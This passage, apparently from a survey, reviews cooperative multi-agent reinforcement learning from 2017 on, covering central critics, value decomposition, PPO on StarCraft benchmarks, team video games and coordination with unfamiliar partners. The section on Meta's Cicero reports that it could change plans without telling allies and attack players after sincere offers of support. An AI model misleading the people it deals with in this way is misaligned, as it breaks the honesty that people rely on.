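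Language models can take over part of that work, as they already have words for most things. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), written for factories, argues for replacing learned numbers with natural language because a human supervisor can then read the messages without decoding them. Large models are slow, however, and a robot may have to react at once. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore keeps the small, fast policies of reinforcement learning and trains them to act on natural-language messages compressed into short lists of numbers. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a language model's reasoning to improve the codes that agents learn, without calling the model while they act. This saves most of the computing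 time, but the agents' messages are still not readable sentences.

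## Training a team on one shared reward, 2017 to 2022

DIAL had used centralised training with decentralised execution for messages. From 2017, researchers extended it to agents' actions, whether or not the agents could communicate. During training, the learning algorithm can use everything a simulator provides, including the full state and every agent's observations and actions. But each agent's policy takes only that agent's own history as input.

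The extra information makes non-stationarity easier to handle. In the example of the robot that waits at a door for its partner to bring a box, suppose the training data record only the robot's own action. The reward for waiting then drops from 10 to 0 when the partner learns another route, and the old records become misleading. If the data also include the partner's action, waiting earns 10 when the partner comes through the door and 0 when it does not. Both facts stay true however often the partner changes its behavior. In general, the probability P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_N) of the next state does not depend on the policies that produced the actions. This removes only part of the difficulty, because the expected total reward also depends on the teammates' later actions, which still change as they learn.

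### A critic that receives everyone's actions

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, built an actor-critic method on this fact. It trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how valuable actions are. The agents need the critic only during training.

In their method, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), agent i's actor μ_i receives only its own observation o_i. Its critic Q_i receives the observations x and the actions of all N agents. Actions are continuous quantities, such as the force with which to move, so backpropagation through the critic can show whether slightly more force would have raised the value. The actor's parameters θ_i then change in that direction:

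∇_θi J = E[ ∇_θi μ_i(o_i) · ∇_ai Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N) ]

J is the expected total reward, and E is an average over stored experience. The last factor is how the value changes with agent i's action when the other agents' actions are held fixed. The factor before it is how agent i's action changes with the parameters.

The clearest test was a task with three coloured landmarks, in which only the speaker sees which one is the target and the listener has to go there. The listener reached the target in 84.0 per cent of games with MADDPG and 32.0 per cent with DDPG, which is the same method except that each critic receives only its own agent's observation and action. With four other standard methods, the rate was between 14 and 25 per cent. Under these methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and moved to a point between the landmarks. If the speaker names the right colour but the listener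 goes the wrong way, the speaker still gets a low reward, and a critic without information about the listener cannot attribute that reward to the listener's mistake. MADDPG's critic also receives the listener's movement, so the speaker learned a usable code even though, unlike in DIAL, no errors flowed back through the message channel.

The advantage was smaller in a task without messages, where two agents had to cover two landmarks. MADDPG roughly halved collisions but brought the agents only slightly closer to the landmarks. The input to each critic also grows with the number of agents. MADDPG gives each agent its own critic because it also handles competing agents with different rewards, whereas Amato assumes a single shared critic for a cooperative team. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), few researchers still use MADDPG itself,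 but central critics have become very common.

### What one agent contributed

A central critic can still give an agent credit for its teammates' work. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with COMA, a method that starts from an older idea, the difference reward. The difference reward measures agent i's contribution by comparing the team's reward with the reward it would have received if agent i had taken some default action, such as doing nothing, while all the others acted as they did. Computing this requires an extra simulation for every agent, and somebody has to choose the default action.

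COMA avoids both requirements. Its critic estimates the value of any joint action, including those the team did not take, so no extra simulation is necessary. In place of a default action, COMA uses the average over all the actions open to the agent, weighted by how likely its policy π_i was to choose them. This gives the counterfactual advantage:

A_i(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ π_i(a′_i | h_i) · Q(s, ⟨**a**_−i, a′_i⟩)

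Here **a**_−i stands for the actions of everyone except agent i, h_i is the agent's history, and the sum runs over the agent's possible actions a′_i. As an example, suppose two robots can each dig or wait, and the critic has learned these values:

| | Robot 2 digs | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 digs** | 10 | 4 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 6 | 0 |

Each robot currently digs half the time, so the average value is 5. In one round robot 1 waits and robot 2 digs, which is worth 6. The ordinary advantage is 6 − 5 = 1 for both robots, so training would make robot 1 more likely to wait. COMA calculates a separate figure for each:

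- Robot 1: 6 − (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = −2
- Robot 2: 6 − (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0) = +3

Robot 1 therefore becomes less likely to wait, and robot 2 more likely to dig. Subtracting the average does not bias the learning, because the average is the same whichever action the robot took. The probabilities of the robot's actions always add up to 1, so a bonus or penalty that applies equally to all of them cancels out.

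The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each possible action of the agent being evaluated. For ten agents with five actions each, it needs five outputs instead of almost ten million.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with one agent per unit. Agents could see only as far as their weapons could reach, and they shared a reward based mainly on damage dealt and taken. These are the average percentages of battles won, with the better of two versions of the independent critics:

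| Team | Hand-written rule | Independent critics | Central critic, ordinary advantage | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 marines** | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| **5 marines** | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| **5 wraiths** | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| **2 dragoons, 3 zealots** | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The central critic added 8 to 27 points, and the counterfactual advantage added another 4 to 10. With the mixed team, however, COMA did much worse than a simple rule of moving into range and attacking one enemy at a time.

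COMA's convergence proof also guarantees only a local optimum. In the climbing game, once the agents have settled on middle and centre, any change by one agent alone has a negative counterfactual advantage, so COMA leaves them there. Foerster and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of exploring together, rather than the centralised critic, limited larger teams.

### Splitting the team's value

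Value-based methods need a different solution, because each agent must be able to pick the action with the highest value without knowing what the others will pick. Training the whole team as one large agent does not make this possible. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found that such training also often left one agent active and the other idle. Once one agent has learned something useful, its partner's experiments mostly lower the team's reward, so the partner learns to do nothing.

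Their method, VDN, assumes that the team's value is approximately a sum of individual values:

Q_tot = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

Each agent has a network that estimates its own term. During training, VDN adds up the terms, compares the total with the team's reward in the usual Q-learning way, and sends the error back through the sum into every network. No agent receives a reward of its own. In the digging example, the networks could learn that digging is worth 4 for robot 1 and 6 for robot 2, and that waiting is worth 0 for both, which reproduces the whole table. Each robot picks its own best action, and together these choices maximise the sum.

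In two-player maze games where agents saw only a few squares around them, VDN clearly outperformed both independent learners and a single central learner. But many team values are not sums. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, noticed that a weaker condition is enough for the agents to choose alone:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

In words, the team's value never falls when one agent's individual value rises. An agent that switches to the action with its highest individual value therefore cannot lower the team's value, whatever the others are doing. If every agent does this, together they choose the best joint action according to Q_tot. Ten agents with five actions each need to compare only 50 values in total to find it.

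QMIX replaces VDN's sum with a small mixing network whose weights are never negative, which guarantees the condition. A second set of networks calculates those weights from the full state, so an agent's value can count for more in one situation than in another. The state can also raise or lower the team's value directly. After training, the agents act using only their own networks, so they no longer need the state or the mixing network.

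A two-step game shows what the team gains. Agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables. In one, every pair of actions earns 7. The other looks like this, with the values that each method learned after 5,000 games of random play:

| Actions | True reward | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A and A** | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| **A and B** | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| **B and A** | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| **B and B** | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

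VDN adds together a separate value for each agent, and a sum cannot represent a bonus that appears only when both agents choose B. VDN therefore undervalued that pair of actions and chose the payoff table in which every entry was 7. It earned 7, while QMIX earned 8.

Neither method can represent the payoffs of the climbing game. QMIX's condition implies that each agent can rank its actions in the same order whatever its partner does. But the row agent's best action is top if the column agent plays left, and middle if it plays centre or right. If QMIX ranks top above middle, it must value (top, centre) at least as highly as (middle, centre), although (top, centre) yields −30 and (middle, centre) yields 7.

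If both agents kept choosing at random, the methods would learn the values that fit the payoffs with the smallest squared error. For a sum, these are 8.8 for the safe pair (bottom and right) and −9.2 for the best pair (top and left). Under QMIX's condition, they are 5 and 4.25, which is closer to the payoffs but still leads the agents to choose the safe pair. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) and other successors set out to represent such payoffs.

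This limit mattered little in the battles Rashid and colleagues used. They compared independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX on six StarCraft II maps. Independent learners never won consistently, and QMIX was best overall. VDN did about as well as QMIX when eight identical marines fought eight others, but with mixed teams it did worse than a simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy. QMIX's agents learned to use their zealots, which fight at close range, to block enemy zealots while their stalkers fired from a distance. Versions of QMIX without the full state, or with only a weighted sum, did not learn as well on the maps with mixed teams.

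### Plain PPO catches up

These tasks grew into the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released in 2019. Each agent controls one unit, sees only its surroundings and has no channel for messages. To beat the game's built-in AI, agents typically have to concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, or retreat while shooting so that slower enemies never reach them. SMAC became the most popular test of centralised training, and researchers competed for the highest win rates with new variants of value decomposition.

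Most of that work neglected proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a standard policy gradient method for single agents whose relatives now also train language models on shared rewards. PPO learns only from fresh experience, while QMIX can reuse old games, and many researchers assumed that this made PPO too wasteful for teams. Its central feature is a limit on how far the policy can move in one update. PPO maximises the average of

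min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage of an action, ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps ρ within the stated limits. With ε at 0.2, an action that went well and had a probability of 10 per cent gains nothing from rising above 12 per cent.

The simplest way to use PPO for a team is to let each agent learn with a critic that receives only its own observations. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) did this in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* with independent PPO, or IPPO, in which the agents also share one set of network parameters. IPPO beat QMIX on three hard maps. It performed poorly without the limit on policy changes, even with a lower learning rate. The researchers suspect that the limit keeps agents from changing too abruptly for their teammates. SMAC also does not trap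 independent learners as the climbing game does. The researchers suggest this is because a battle has many steps, which may let agents break a difficult simultaneous decision into a series of easier ones.

The larger study that changed opinion came four months later. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared IPPO with multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO, which differs only in that its critic also receives information about the whole game. On 15 of 23 SMAC maps, MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX all won more than 90 per cent of battles. These are the median win rates on some of the others, after up to ten million steps of training:

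| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 marines against 6** | 89.1 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| **27 marines against 30** | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| **6 zealots against 24 zerglings in a corridor** | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| **6 hydralisks against 8 zealots** | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| **3 stalkers, 5 zealots against 3 stalkers, 6 zealots** | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Yu and colleagues gave QMIX an equally large search for good settings. Some of the differences are uncertain, since MAPPO or IPPO varied by more than 30 points from run to run on the last two maps. Other researchers have obtained nearly perfect results with a better-tuned QMIX, so 9.4 per cent is not the method's limit. The comparison does show that a team can do without specialised mechanisms on these maps. COMA, which was built for credit assignment, had performed clearly worse than QMIX and MADDPG in an earlier benchmark that Yu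 and colleagues cite.

The result held in other games. In a simulated football drill with three attackers against one defender, MAPPO scored in 88 per cent of attempts, QMIX in 8 per cent and CDS, a more specialised method, in 77 per cent. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, MAPPO and IPPO did about equally well in two-player games, with 23.9 and 24.0 points. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0, IPPO 20.8 and VDN 21.3. These scores and the battle of 27 marines suggest that a central critic becomes more useful as the team grows. Yu and colleagues ran the experiments on a desktop computer with one graphics card, whereas the famous earlier successes of such methods had used hundreds.

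PPO needed different settings from those that work for one agent, however, and five of them mattered most:

- **Scaling.** They rescaled the critic's targets to a stable range, because the team's rewards change a great deal as it improves.
- **Critic input.** The critic did best with both global information and the details of the agent it was judging. Simply joining all the agents' observations together worked badly, especially in large teams.
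- **Reuse of data.** They passed over each batch of experience only 5 to 10 times on hard tasks. Splitting the batch into smaller parts hurt, and with four parts MAPPO failed on every map in that test.
- **Size of policy changes.** The best values of ε were below 0.2, the usual choice for one agent. Small values slowed learning but made it more stable.
- **Batch size.** Below a critical amount of experience per update, the final policy was poor. Far above it, the extra experience was mostly wasted.

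Reusing less data and limiting policy changes both keep teammates from changing quickly, and Yu and colleagues think they help by reducing non-stationarity. The settings probably also explain why MAPPO did better in their study than in the comparison by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. In that comparison, an early version of MAPPO never won in the corridor, while IPPO won 80 per cent of battles there. With the settings above, MAPPO won all of them. Yu and colleagues left open how PPO would do with continuous actions, and nearly all of their teams consisted of agents with the same abilities.

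### Winning without looking

By 2022 the best methods won almost every battle in SMAC. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents needed to observe the battle. They trained MAPPO and QMIX agents whose policies received only the agent's identity number and the current time step. Such agents can do little more than play back a fixed sequence of actions. On several maps, including the one where two stalkers and three zealots fight an identical team, these blind agents did as well as agents with normal observations. At least one blind team learned a good policy on all but four maps.

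In a second test, the researchers hid all the information about the battle and tried to predict QMIX's team value from the time step alone. For most of a battle, the typical error was just 5 to 10 per cent of the average value.

Blind agents succeed because SMAC starts every battle on a map with the same units in nearly the same places, and little happens at random afterwards. SMAC therefore barely tests partial observability, because agents have little to find out when events hardly vary. Units also start close together and can see further than they can shoot, so most agents already have the information they need.

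SMACv2 changes SMAC by choosing each team's units at random, placing them at random, and giving each type of unit its real sight and attack range from the game. In one group of maps described in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each unit has a 45 per cent chance of being a marine, 45 per cent of being a marauder, and 10 per cent of being a medivac, which heals others. Teams have 5, 10 or 20 units.

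Blind agents failed on every new map. The normal methods won roughly half their battles against equal teams and very few when 20 units faced 23. Against equal teams, larger battles were no harder than smaller ones. QMIX generally did somewhat better than MAPPO and had a large lead on two maps. However, it needed more memory, and MAPPO was still improving on some maps when training stopped. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically. The results on this harder benchmark therefore still support simple methods, but they no longer show PPO ahead of value decomposition.

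Ellis and colleagues also added a variant that makes agents depend on what their teammates know. Only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it from then on, and in the hardest setting no other agent ever sees it. Agents can't send each other messages, so they have to infer the enemy's presence from their teammates' behaviour. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these battles when every agent could see the enemies, but won few of them in the hardest setting.

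It is less certain that SMACv2 tests teamwork much better. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. Memory clearly improved results in only 16 of them. It helped on all 12 maps from SMAX, a reimplementation of the StarCraft battles, but one agent's information helped to predict another's actions on only two-thirds of both the old maps (6 of 9) and the new ones (2 of 3). Three new maps are too few to settle the matter, and a statistical link does not show that agents need each other's information. The only suite that passed all their tests was three small tasks from the MADDPG paper, including the one with the speaker and listener. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) had already called for environments in which agents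 must use memory to reason about their teammates.

### Newer methods and larger teams

Researchers still use the old maps. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a value-decomposition method that succeeds with six hydralisks against eight zealots, where VDN and others nearly fail, and wins almost every battle on the corridor map. This is progress for value decomposition, but MAPPO had already won 88 and 100 per cent of battles on those two maps in 2021. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on COMA with a critic that uses attention. Only the critic is more complex, so the agents act as quickly as before. A SMACv2 experiment takes 48 hours on one processor core.

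Other work reduces the reliance on detailed rewards. SMAC normally rewards the team for any damage it does, so agents get feedback on their progress long before they win. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) reports that with sparse rewards, IPPO won no battles of three marines against three, a map on which it had won every battle with the usual rewards. A new method that trains agents to reach a goal learned faster than IPPO and MAPPO on SMACv2. MAPPO finished ahead of it with five agents, but the new method won more often with ten.

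Much of the recent work on larger teams has focused on the networks. Transformers can treat a team as a sequence of agents, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words, but attention compares every pair of positions in the sequence, which means 100 comparisons for ten agents and 10,000 for a hundred. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) replaces attention with a running summary that the network updates agent by agent, so computation grows in proportion to team size. It matched the leading transformer method on a range of benchmarks. Sable, a system described in *Oryx* (2025), also needs computation proportional to team size when the agents act, and the computation per step does not increase as a game goes on. Oryx adapts Sable to learn from recorded games without playing new ones.

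A single network can also learn several team tasks from such recordings. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learned to send two warehouse robots quickly through the aisles in search of a shelf. In another task, where a collision ends the game, it learned to park finished agents in a corner, out of the others' way. Larger models did better only up to a certain size, which was smaller for easier tasks.

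Networks that require less computation make larger teams practical, but whether a team learns efficiently depends on the task. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) compares how many training examples a team and a single learner need for the same task. If the task splits into K similar and independent parts, the team can learn from about 1/K as many examples. The more the parts depend on one another, the more coordination reduces this advantage.

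## Large team games and unfamiliar partners, 2018 to 2025

A StarCraft battle in SMAC is short and involves at most a few dozen units. In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI trained teams of agents on two commercial video games that take far longer and that people play professionally. Neither company gave its agents a way to send each other messages, so these games are a good test of how much coordination can arise without messages.

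### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, a mode of the first-person game Quake III Arena, each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base. Players can tag opponents to send them home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to play two against two on maps that changed every game. Each agent saw only its own view of the game, as an 84 × 84 pixel image, and could communicate only through its actions.

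The researchers trained 30 agents at the same time and drew the teammates and opponents for each game from this population, so every agent had to work with many partners. Training lasted about 450,000 games, equivalent to more than four years of continuous play.

Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a game has 4,500 steps and just one result. The researchers therefore also used the game's points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. Each agent had its own set of weights that turned these points into a reward. From time to time, an agent copied the policy and weights of a clearly stronger one, sometimes with small random changes. The agents learned from individual rewards, while selection favoured the rewards that led to team wins.

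In a tournament with 40 human players, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. Neither the agents nor the people could talk to each other. Faster reactions and better aim explain some of the gap, since the agents hit 80 per cent of their tags and people only 48 per cent. But in *Capture the Flag*, a 2019 update, Jaderberg and colleagues report that strong players won only 21 per cent of games against agents with a built-in delay of about a quarter of a second. Participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than human teammates.

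Midway through training, the agents often followed a teammate, but later they mostly stopped doing this and divided the work. One neuron in an agent's network was active only when its teammate held the flag.

The agents had more trouble with opponents who could talk. Two professional games testers, who could discuss tactics, played against a fixed pair of agents. On changing maps, the testers won only 25 per cent of games, even after twelve hours of practice. But on a single complex map, they won consistently after six hours. They had worked out the agents' usual routes, drawn a map, and told each other exactly when to move. The agents could not learn during these games, so the testers succeeded by adapting as well as by communicating.

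### OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that played the strategy game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes some 20,000 decisions, each from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. Five copies of one network, each with its own memory, controlled the heroes. The system supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules handled some tasks, such as buying items.

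The system trained with PPO, playing mostly against its latest version and sometimes against older ones. In April 2019 OpenAI said it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months.

To share the reward, Berner and colleagues used a number called team spirit, τ. If hero i earns ρ_i and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r_i = (1 − τ) · ρ_i + τ · ρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, so that the average is 2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 and each of the others 0.6. With τ at 1, all five receive 2. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In smaller experiments, agents learned fastest with τ at 0 at the beginning and at 0.5 somewhat later. Early in training, an agent can more easily learn which of its own actions worked from an individual reward, but only the shared reward matches the team's goal.

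On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 public games over four days and won 99.4 per cent of them, or 99.0 per cent excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned. Of the 3,193 teams that played it, 29 beat it at least once.

OpenAI (2018) wrote that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. A channel was largely unnecessary because Dota 2 shows each player everything that any teammate can see, so the five networks received almost identical observations. The final system also contained a link that was close to a channel. Before each decision, it took a quarter of the numbers that each network had computed from its observations, compared them across networks, and passed the largest value for each entry to all five. CommNet did much the same with averages. The link was meant to share the few observations that differed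 between heroes. Berner and colleagues suspected that those observations were unnecessary but did not test this.

Capture the Flag is the better evidence that coordination can arise without messages, because each agent had only its own view of the game. It shows that two agents can learn to defend, attack and divide the work just by playing together.

Both systems also worked with people to some extent. OpenAI Five had trained only alongside copies of itself, and OpenAI was surprised at how well it played in mixed teams. The evidence is mostly testers' reports that they felt supported by their artificial teammates. Cooperating with unfamiliar partners may be easier in these games, because a player running home with a flag needs protection no matter who trained it. It is much harder when an action means something only by agreement.

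### Why good teams fail with strangers

Lewis's signalling game has two opposite codes that work equally well, so separately trained teams can settle on different ones. Suppose the signals are "red" and "blue" and tell the receiver whether to play a card or discard it. A right choice scores 1 and a wrong one 0. In team A "red" means play, and in team B "blue" does. This is what happens when the teams mix:

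| | Receiver from team A | Receiver from team B |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender from team A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sender from team B** | 0 | 1 |

If half of all teams learn each code, two strangers average 0.5, the same as guessing. Strangers with opposite codes are wrong every time, which is worse than guessing. More training does not help, since each team already scores perfectly with itself. Real games involve many such choices. If a game has ten, two separately trained teams agree on all of them only once in 1,024 cases.

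Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself, and cross-play tests agents from separate training runs together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced zero-shot coordination, the problem of building agents that do well with partners they have never met and have no time to study. Hu and colleagues assumed that the partners' designers were trying to solve the same problem. Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader problem in which an agent joins an existing group, such as a team of football robots, whose members may not have been designed to work with strangers. The agent usually has to learn how its teammates behave while playing with them.

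The standard test is Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards. Together they must build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players share a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. The team loses a life for playing a wrong card, and the game ends when it has lost three. Since hints are scarce, good players give them extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a team in which hinting "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left, whatever its colour.

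Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

### Other-play

Their remedy starts from the fact that some strategies differ only in naming. Suppose two strangers must each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, since they pay more. But nothing distinguishes those nine, so two strangers who each pick one of them match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both choose the tenth lever, they earn 0.9 every time.

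Other-play finds such strategies by training an agent π¹ with a partner π² whose names for things have been shuffled:

π* = arg max E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Here J is the team's expected reward, and φ is drawn at random from the game's symmetries, the ways of renaming things that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. During training each agent sees the cards in its own random colouring, so one agent's "blue" hint may reach its partner as "green". A rule such as "blue means play your first card" then fails four times out of five, while a hint that only describes the cards still works.

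| Training method | With itself | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Self-play and other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play and card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **All three** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In card prediction, the agent also learns to predict whether each of its own cards is safe to play or discard. Card prediction alone helped more than other-play alone, apparently because it encourages agents to rely on what they know about the cards. Both methods barely reduced self-play performance.

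Other-play does not remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works however the colours are rearranged. The method also needs someone to list the symmetries beforehand. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a way to learn them instead, including some that go beyond renaming. Agents trained with eleven learned symmetries averaged 23.59 points when the same symmetries scrambled their partners' play.

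Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, using the same decks for both agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The difference is large, though the comparison is small. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so good cross-play within one training method does not guarantee that an agent can play with people.

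### Partners for people in Overcooked

Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, became the other main test. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) showed that agents trained without human data played very well with copies of themselves but drastically worse with a model of a human player. One solution is to record people playing and train the agent with a model that imitates them, but collecting the recordings is expensive.

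*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021) proposed Fictitious Co-Play, which needs no recordings of human play. It first trains self-play agents separately and saves copies of each at several points in training. It then trains a new agent to score as high as possible with all of them. The finished agents follow different conventions and the early copies play clumsily, so the new agent cannot depend on a single convention or on perfect play. With unfamiliar people, it scored significantly higher than agents trained through self-play, in an ordinary population or with a human model, and people strongly preferred it.

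Fictitious Co-Play works only to the extent that its training partners resemble real ones. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which onion soup is the quickest way to score, so all the self-play agents cook it. When a person decides to make tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it, because none of its training partners ever made tomato soup.

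Other researchers choose the training partners more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looks for conventions that work well when both partners follow the same one but badly when they follow different ones, and trains an agent to handle all of them. In its Overcooked study, this agent was the only one to beat the average score of 3.25 that participants achieved with an expert human partner, though the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.045).

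### Cicero and human language

An agent can also start with conventions people already use. This is almost unavoidable in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and then move at the same time. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, which combined a language model with a planner trained partly by reinforcement learning. The planner used the conversation to estimate what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan.

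Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Meta, which built it, reported that its average score was more than double that of the human players and that it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. Using human language, which the other players already understood, greatly helped it succeed with strangers.

Bakhtin and colleagues based Cicero's messages on the moves it intended to make at the time of writing, which kept it from announcing one plan while holding another. But Cicero revised its plans as the conversation went on, and nothing required it to keep a promise or tell an ally that its plan had changed. It also did not consider how breaking a promise would affect trust later in the game. An ally could therefore receive a sincere offer of support and still be attacked.

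### Agents that write their own strategy

Research on Hanabi has since moved towards agents that are less specialised for one version of the game. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes a single agent that can play with different numbers of players and cooperate with agents trained for other versions. Many earlier methods for playing with unfamiliar partners worked only with two players.

The largest recent advance came from general-purpose language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a model the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that plays it well with strangers. The model could test the program only with copies of itself, and made no further decisions once the games began. The table shows scores in three kitchens from Overcooked V2, a harder version of Overcooked. Each cell gives a method's score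 when paired with itself, then its score with partners from separate runs of the same method.

| Method | Demo Cook | Grounded Coordination | Test-Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
| **Other-play** | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | 22 / 1 | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |

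In the Test-Time kitchens, partners must form a convention during the game, which older methods cannot do. The models' programs signal which convention they will follow, detect when the partner departs from it, and then switch conventions.

Separate runs of one model share everything the model had already learned, so they are not complete strangers. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these kitchens. But programs written by different companies' models worked together better than agents made by the older methods did with others made by the same method. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the kitchens, and programs also cooperated well in two new kitchens designed for the study. People meeting for the first time also have shared knowledge, so it is reasonable to rely on it to some extent.

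Results in Hanabi are more mixed. Chirra and colleagues also tested agents with bots trained on human games and with a bot that follows written conventions popular among human players. In these tests, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, unlike in the test with the board game club.

| Method | With itself | With separate runs | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows written conventions |
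|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent PPO** | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| **Independent PPO with more random play in training** | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| **Off-belief learning** | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1's program, given the conventions** | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| **Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program** | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning limits how much hidden meaning agents can read into one another's past moves. Both it and the more random form of PPO practically solve cross-play between separate runs, but they fail with the bot that follows written conventions. Self-play cannot reveal which conventions a particular group of people has adopted, but the language model can use them when they are written down. Paired with that bot, its program scored 14.87 without the written conventions and 20.25 with them.

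The program is weaker in other respects, probably because it is hard to write rules for what a long series of moves implies about hidden cards. The last row of the table shows a combination of the two approaches, in which a neural network learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from the moves the program would have made. The network kept nearly all of its skill and scored higher with the rule-following bot than that bot scores with itself (21.05).

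### What still fails

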